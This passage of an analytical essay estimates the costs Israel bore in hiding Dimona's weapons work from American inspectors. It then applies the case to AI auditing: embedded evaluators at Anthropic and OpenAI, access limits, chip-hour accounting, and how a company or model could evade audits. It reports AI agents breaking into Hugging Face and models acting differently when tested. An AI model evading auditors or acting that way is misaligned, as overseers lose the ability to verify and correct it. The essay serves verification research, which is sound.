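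Other assumptions make the figure too low. If "weeks" meant six, the cost would double to 1.8 million pounds. The calculation also leaves out materials, any production lost while the staff prepared, and the pay of defense ministry escorts and security officers. It would also omit the underground plant's crew if the budget did not include their salaries. For a few senior scientists, pay is a poor measure of the loss. Israel had few people who could run a reactor or a reprocessing plant, so diverting them for three weeks could have delayed work that nobody else could do.

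### Lost running time and fuel kept for show

The reactor time lost to the visits may have mattered more than the money spent on salaries. Cohen and Burr write that the Israelis never returned used fuel to France and instead reprocessed the reactor's core every six months. If they are right, the operators must have been using undeclared fuel, because the declared fuel was still on the site in 1967.

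To put the declared load back for a visit, operators would have had to empty and refill the reactor one extra time. If each step took seven to ten days, the reactor would have stood idle for two to three weeks longer than during a normal fuel change. At 26 megawatts, it would have lost roughly 0.4 to 0.5 kilograms of plutonium output, or about 5 percent of a year's production. The extra loss would have been much smaller if the reactor had to stop for repairs anyway.

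Stopping the underground plant for a visit might have cost nothing. According to Vanunu, it ran for only 34 weeks a year when he worked there. If the first crew worked to a similar schedule, the managers could have arranged the visit for one of the other 18 weeks.

Leaving fuel unprocessed for inspection was probably a greater sacrifice. In April 1967 the storage pond held fuel containing about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium, slightly more than the 4.4 kilograms in one of the cores Vanunu described. If Israel had reprocessed it, the next team would have found the pond empty and asked where the fuel was. Israel may therefore have had material for one fewer bomb on the eve of the Six-Day War, though it could still extract the plutonium once the visits ended. Israel had also promised to return the first load to France, and may have held it back partly for that reason.

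### Research, students and diplomacy

If research took about 5 million pounds a year, it cost more than five times as much as the preparation in the illustration. At the 1966 team's figure of $5 million, research would have been half the budget. But much of it was useful. Dimona's scientists published papers and studied uranium and plutonium metal, which was valuable to a weapons program, and the site produced radioisotopes for medicine and industry. Teaching technical students also gave Israel more trained people. Research was a cost of the cover only if the program would otherwise have dropped it, and the visitors did not identify any such research in their reports.

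The United States paid for some of the research at Dimona, which was one of the more convincing parts of Israel's cover. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in 1966 that American government agencies were supporting some projects there with money channeled through the Weizmann Institute and Soreq. The visiting American team took these ties as further evidence that the site was a research center.

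The deception's diplomatic effects can't be measured in money. Kennedy's threats in 1963 came from American suspicion that Israel wanted the bomb, and an open weapons program would have confirmed it and probably increased the pressure. The cover story also protected relations that Israel valued. In early 1964 the United States was working on a tank deal with Israel and had invited Eshkol for a state visit, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

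Eshkol's concession over Nasser was a clearer harm from the deception. He could not easily claim that the site was peaceful and keep objecting when Johnson wanted to tell Nasser the same thing. At least one of Eshkol's colleagues thought secrecy was losing Israel support. Sputnik News reports that Golda Meir, his foreign minister, proposed rallying American Jews by admitting that the program existed, arguing that "our situation will be stronger when the struggle becomes public."

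### Whether secrecy delayed the bomb

The underground plant was finished in about 1965, over a year after the reactor started up, and the French sources mention unexplained delays in building it. If Hersh's dates are right, the builders took about three years after work resumed in 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1967 team thought Israel could build a plant handling 50 to 100 tonnes of fuel a year in 12 to 18 months. The secret plant was similar in size, since the standard flow Vanunu described comes to about 54 tonnes over 34 weeks. On these figures, it took 18 months to two years longer than an ordinary plant would have.

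Concealment does not account for all of that extra time. The American figure was a rough estimate by visitors who had not allowed for digging out six levels or adding workshops for bomb cores. De Gaulle's decision to end official French support in 1960 may also have disrupted the work. A historian would need Saint-Gobain's construction schedule and its correspondence with the Israelis to separate these causes.

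A late reprocessing plant would have delayed the first bomb only if irradiated fuel was already waiting for it, and for most of this period there was none. The reactor began its full-power trial only in December 1964. The first load of fuel then needed about four months at that power to reach the 400 megawatt-days per tonne that Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume for weapons production, and weeks or months more to cool. Even with no visitors to deceive, the operators could hardly have extracted much plutonium before the second half of 1965. They reportedly began in 1966, so the delay at this stage was probably between a few months and a year.

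Mechanical problems that had little to do with hiding the reprocessing plant delayed the reactor. The report that Brown forwarded lists cracked shafts in the cooling-tower fans, swollen plugs above the fuel elements and a burned-out bearing in a blower. In December 1960 American intelligence expected Israel to produce some weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 or 1964. Israel did so two or three years later than forecast, but the reactor's late start accounts for much of the delay.

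Israel reportedly assembled two or three nuclear devices just before the 1967 war, which also suggests that concealment did not slow plutonium production much. Running at 26 megawatts for 85 percent of the time, the reactor would have made about 14.5 kilograms of plutonium between March 1965 and the end of 1966, enough for three cores of the size Vanunu described. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the program knows the size of the first cores or the reactor's real output. But if the visits had badly disrupted production, Israel would have had trouble making even two devices.

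The program's schedule depended on more than plutonium. According to the National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'*, which summarizes Cohen's book, Israel did not complete the development phase of the project until late 1966. Getting plutonium a year earlier would not have produced a usable bomb if the rest of the device was not ready.

The National Security Archive argues that Israel might never have completed Dimona if the United States had discovered the project soon after work began, instead of in late 1960, and had pressured both France and Israel.

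## What the case suggests about deceiving AI auditors

A company that builds AI systems could in principle do what Israel did at Dimona and show outside auditors a harmless operation while running an undeclared one. It might train a model (the program at the core of an AI system) without telling them, or put a model they had tested to a use the company had denied. Auditors would want to know how much the company would have to spend or give up to hide such work. No auditor is known to have caught an AI company doing this, so there is no modern estimate to compare with Dimona's. The Israeli case is still useful because it shows which checks failed against a host that had prepared for them, and why Israel had to spend or give up so little to pass them.

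### What auditors can examine

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework with four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the external auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." This is a narrower job than looking for undeclared work, so an auditor could confirm that every control on the declared systems works without learning that the company has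 another system.

European regulators have a legal right to inspect AI models, whereas the Americans had no comparable right at Dimona. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can only request access to models it knows about, but that access can be through the model's interface or by other technical means, and can include source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse.

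Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic was the first to act, and said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers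 employee-level access* lists the same three categories as material Anthropic is allowed to redact from METR's reports, so it is unclear whether METR can study the designs without publishing them or cannot see them at all. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

OpenAI's program is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). But OpenAI decides what each assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded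 the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, their access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable.

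| Auditor and company | People and time | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions | NDTV |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve | NDTV |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees whom OpenAI selects | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence | Apollo Research; UA.News |
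| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of past runs | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |

### Outputs, internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions or tasks and study the output. Such testing misses a lot even when the developer is honest. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. If the developer is dishonest, a black-box test has the same weakness as the interviews at Dimona, because the auditor learns about the model they are given but cannot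 tell whether the company has others.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a related objection to testing only the finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst failures may occur earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use, which a test of the model cannot show.

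White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and observe the calculations it performs. This is closer to the sampling that Israel refused, because the auditor no longer depends on the model's answers. Goodfire's researchers will do this kind of work during OpenAI's training runs. But an auditor can learn from a sample only about its source, as with Dimona's declared fuel, and could study a declared model's weights for months without finding any sign of an undeclared model.

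To find undeclared work, auditors need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documents, training data and the company's own test results. Records of computing use and interviews with staff serve the same purpose. The best recent example is a separate study that METR carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on computing, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. A year earlier, METR had reviewed a pilot risk report using existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

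The fuller access produced findings that no test of a released product could have. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But after reading a private version of the company's report, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic volunteered this material, so the episode doesn't show whether METR could have found the models if Anthropic had wanted to hide them.

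Most current assessments assume that the developer is cooperating. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, mainly to find out whether a model is covertly working against the developer. The developer is therefore the auditor's partner and a possible victim. The method can catch a false claim about a declared model, but like the uranium balance at Dimona, it starts from a list the host wrote. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This could lead the team beyond the list, because nobody can fully verify the claim without knowing everything the company runs. The agreed limits on which models and periods the team can examine make that harder.

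### What a false front would cost

Of the five kinds of cost at Dimona, extra construction was probably the largest. An AI developer would face a similar expense only if it housed its undeclared work separately. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, along with the buildings, electricity and cooling to run them. As with the reprocessing plant, most of that spending would be needed even if the work were done openly, and only the added expense of keeping it separate would be a cost of concealment. If the company used its declared chips instead, it would have nothing extra to build, but it would have to account for the chip time in its records.

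Preparing to deceive an embedded auditor might take a lot of work because the auditor can compare so much material. The 1965 visitors checked a few entries in one log. METR had test scores, computing data, headcounts, interviews and informal Slack polls of employees, which different people had produced for different reasons. A false account would have to fit all of them. The 1964 team had far less material, but caught a discrepancy in Israel's uranium figures by asking different people the same question.

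Limits on normal operation would probably hamper an AI company more than they hampered Israel. Reprocessing is a self-contained job, and 150 people could do it behind a door that nobody else used. AI researchers share code and computing and constantly exchange results, so a team that had to stay out of sight would be much less productive. This is a judgment about how such companies work, since nobody has measured the loss. The loss also depends on whether auditors can see the shared tools. At OpenAI, auditors cannot read Slack, so staff would have less reason to change how they use it.

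An AI company, on the other hand, would need almost no extra effort to present a believable front. Dimona's managers had to find research projects, students and visiting scientists for a site whose main purpose was to make plutonium. An AI developer already has a real business, which auditors would expect to find. In 1965 the Americans wondered why Israel would spend so much on a mere research center. Heavy spending on chips is normal in the AI industry, so it would not give an auditor a similar reason for suspicion.

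The last category, diplomacy, becomes negotiating access and defending the limits on it. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

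The fear of losing secrets is reasonable, as Israel's appeal to sovereignty was. An honest company would cite it and a dishonest one might too, so it is a poor guide to whether a company has anything worse to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the work would give others a roadmap for going faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

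Unlike the Dimona visitors, AI auditors can make a refusal public. Israel's refusal to allow smear samples in 1967 stayed in secret American files. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company that refuses access now has to consider what outsiders will conclude from the refusal.

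### How often the auditors come

The January 1965 team was at Dimona for about 10½ hours. The next team arrived 427 days later, so Americans were on site for about 0.1 percent of that period. Short, rare visits are easy to prepare for because the staff can return to normal work as soon as the visitors leave.

The share of staff time that preparation takes up can be written as:

visits a year × weeks of preparation for each ÷ 52

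Like the earlier illustration of Dimona's costs, the table assumes three weeks for each visit. It is also an illustration, not an estimate for Dimona or any AI company. The last two columns show the salary cost as a share of Dimona's 1967 budget.

| Visits a year | Time of the staff involved | Cost if all 1,200 staff prepared | Cost if only the 160 technical staff prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
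| 2, as Kennedy asked | 12% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 23% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 69% | 35% | 4.6% |
| 18 or more | 100% | 50% | 6.7% |

The cost of deception depends heavily on how often visitors come, but also on how many people have to prepare. If a small group could have readied the site, even monthly visits would have cost less than a twentieth of the budget. The reactor would have lost a larger share of its running time. If it lost two to three weeks each time the declared fuel was put back for a visit, twelve visits would have taken 24 to 36 weeks out of the year. This supports Kennedy's request for two visits a year, though two would still have left Israel most of the year to run the reactor.

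The 69 percent figure is probably too high, because people get faster at a task they repeat every month. Managers would also keep the false front in place between audits instead of rebuilding it each time. If auditors were always present, the company could no longer prepare between visits and would have to run two separate operations permanently, one for the auditors to see and one hidden from them. Israel already ran its underground plant this way, with its own staff and passes. The hardest things to hide from a resident inspector would have been those the plant shared with the rest of the site, such as fuel deliveries, the reactor's schedule and the people going in and out of a building with only a few offices.

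Unannounced visits would have a similar effect with much less effort from the auditor. Israel knew the dates of visits weeks ahead. A host without that notice must be ready every day, so a few surprise visits could be harder to prepare for than monthly ones on a fixed schedule.

The new arrangements give auditors far more time than the Americans had. METR's study of Anthropic took about 1,100 working hours, assuming a 40-hour week, compared with 31.5 for the three men who went to Dimona in January 1965. But the work at OpenAI has agreed start dates and periods. An auditor present for six weeks can say little about the rest of the year without reliable records from those months.

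Time on site can also go to waste. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that banks get teams of examiners who follow long-established procedures, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to use most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. The scientists at Dimona used up much of a ten-hour day with long talks, and a large company could use up six auditors' time without intending to.

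### Counting chips

The most promising checks at Dimona, such as looking for krypton-85 downwind, did not depend on what the Israelis chose to show. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to track the chips. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights the chip was processing. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how those weights had come about. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock in secret. Monitoring sales addresses the problem of undeclared supplies, such as Israel's Argentine yellowcake.

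A simpler version would be a material balance for computing, in which the auditor compares the hours that a company's chips could have run with the hours its records explain. Suppose the company has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If they run at 40 percent of their peak speed, one percent of that time is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, the auditor would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chip-hours. By comparison, the 1965 team at Dimona accepted a gap of about 3 percent in its uranium balance.

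The balance is much better at detecting very large runs. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ calculations, forty times the EU's threshold and closer to the scale of the most powerful models, would use about 32 percent of the same chips' time for the year, far too much to be a bookkeeping error. So an auditor with honest totals could be fairly sure that a company had not secretly trained a leading model on its declared chips, but much less sure about a smaller one.

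Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of what a company has achieved. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought most of the acceleration was due to AI itself. An auditor who had watched only the chips would have missed the change, which METR found from test scores and interviews.

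In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how countries could check one another's large AI projects. They describe six largely independent approaches, so that a failure in one need not defeat the others. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The researchers are optimistic about what the combination could eventually do, but warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

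One of the methods Shavit's plan builds on is proof of learning, in which a developer keeps checkpoints as evidence of how a model was trained. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a dishonest developer can defeat existing versions. They argued that a firm guarantee would need a better theoretical understanding of how training works. Their result does not affect chip tracking or whistleblowers, but it is a reason not to treat a company's training records as proof on their own.

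### Where the comparison breaks down

Some things would be easier to hide at an AI company than they were at Dimona. Israel had to disguise six underground levels, and reportedly bricked up lifts, which might have left fresh plaster for a visitor to notice. Altering a computer record can leave no such trace, so auditors have good reason to want important logs copied as the systems create them and stored where the company cannot change them. A model is also only a set of files, so it lacks physical signs such as the glow of spent fuel in a storage pond or the release of gas.

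Finding a hidden site would also prove less in an AI audit. An American who found the reprocessing plant at Dimona would have settled the matter. An auditor who discovered an unlisted data center would still have to establish what it had been used for, because chips that can train an undeclared model can also run a customer service program.

The model itself can also mislead the auditor. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Nobody at the company has to arrange this, and the developer may be deceived along with the auditor. There was no parallel at Dimona, where the reactor ran the same way whether or not Americans were in the building.

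A large data center would be harder to hide, because chip makers, builders and electricity companies keep their own records of what they supply. Israel had the same problem with its suppliers in Argentina and Norway, and American officials learned of both sales. But they could not connect the uranium to the reactor. An auditor who can see a company's chip purchases but not its computing logs would be in a similar position.

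The greatest difference is that an AI company has less power over its employees than Israel had. Israel could treat disclosure as a crime against the state, and it imprisoned Vanunu. An AI company can sue or dismiss people who talk, but they can resign and join a competitor. Within days, Reuters obtained details of the private talks between evaluators and the companies from people who were not supposed to discuss them. An undeclared project that needed hundreds of researchers would stay secret only if none of them talked.

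But a leak only helps if someone acts on it. When Israelis reported the separation plant in February 1967, Washington sent another team and received another favorable report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI could lead to a similar result. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee revealed something OpenAI was hiding, Apollo would need other proof or the company's confirmation before publishing it. Apollo can at least tell the public if OpenAI declines to attest. It must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, which could discourage the people with the most to say.

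The companies also choose who audits them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. No record shows that Israel could reject individual Americans. With a veto, it might have kept out Edwin Kintner, the visitor who worried Dostrovsky most. METR and Transluce take no payment for their work at the two companies, which removes one kind of pressure, but they still need permission to return.

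AI companies cannot claim sovereignty as Israel did, because they are subject to the law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack. The allegations are unproven, but a court can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath.
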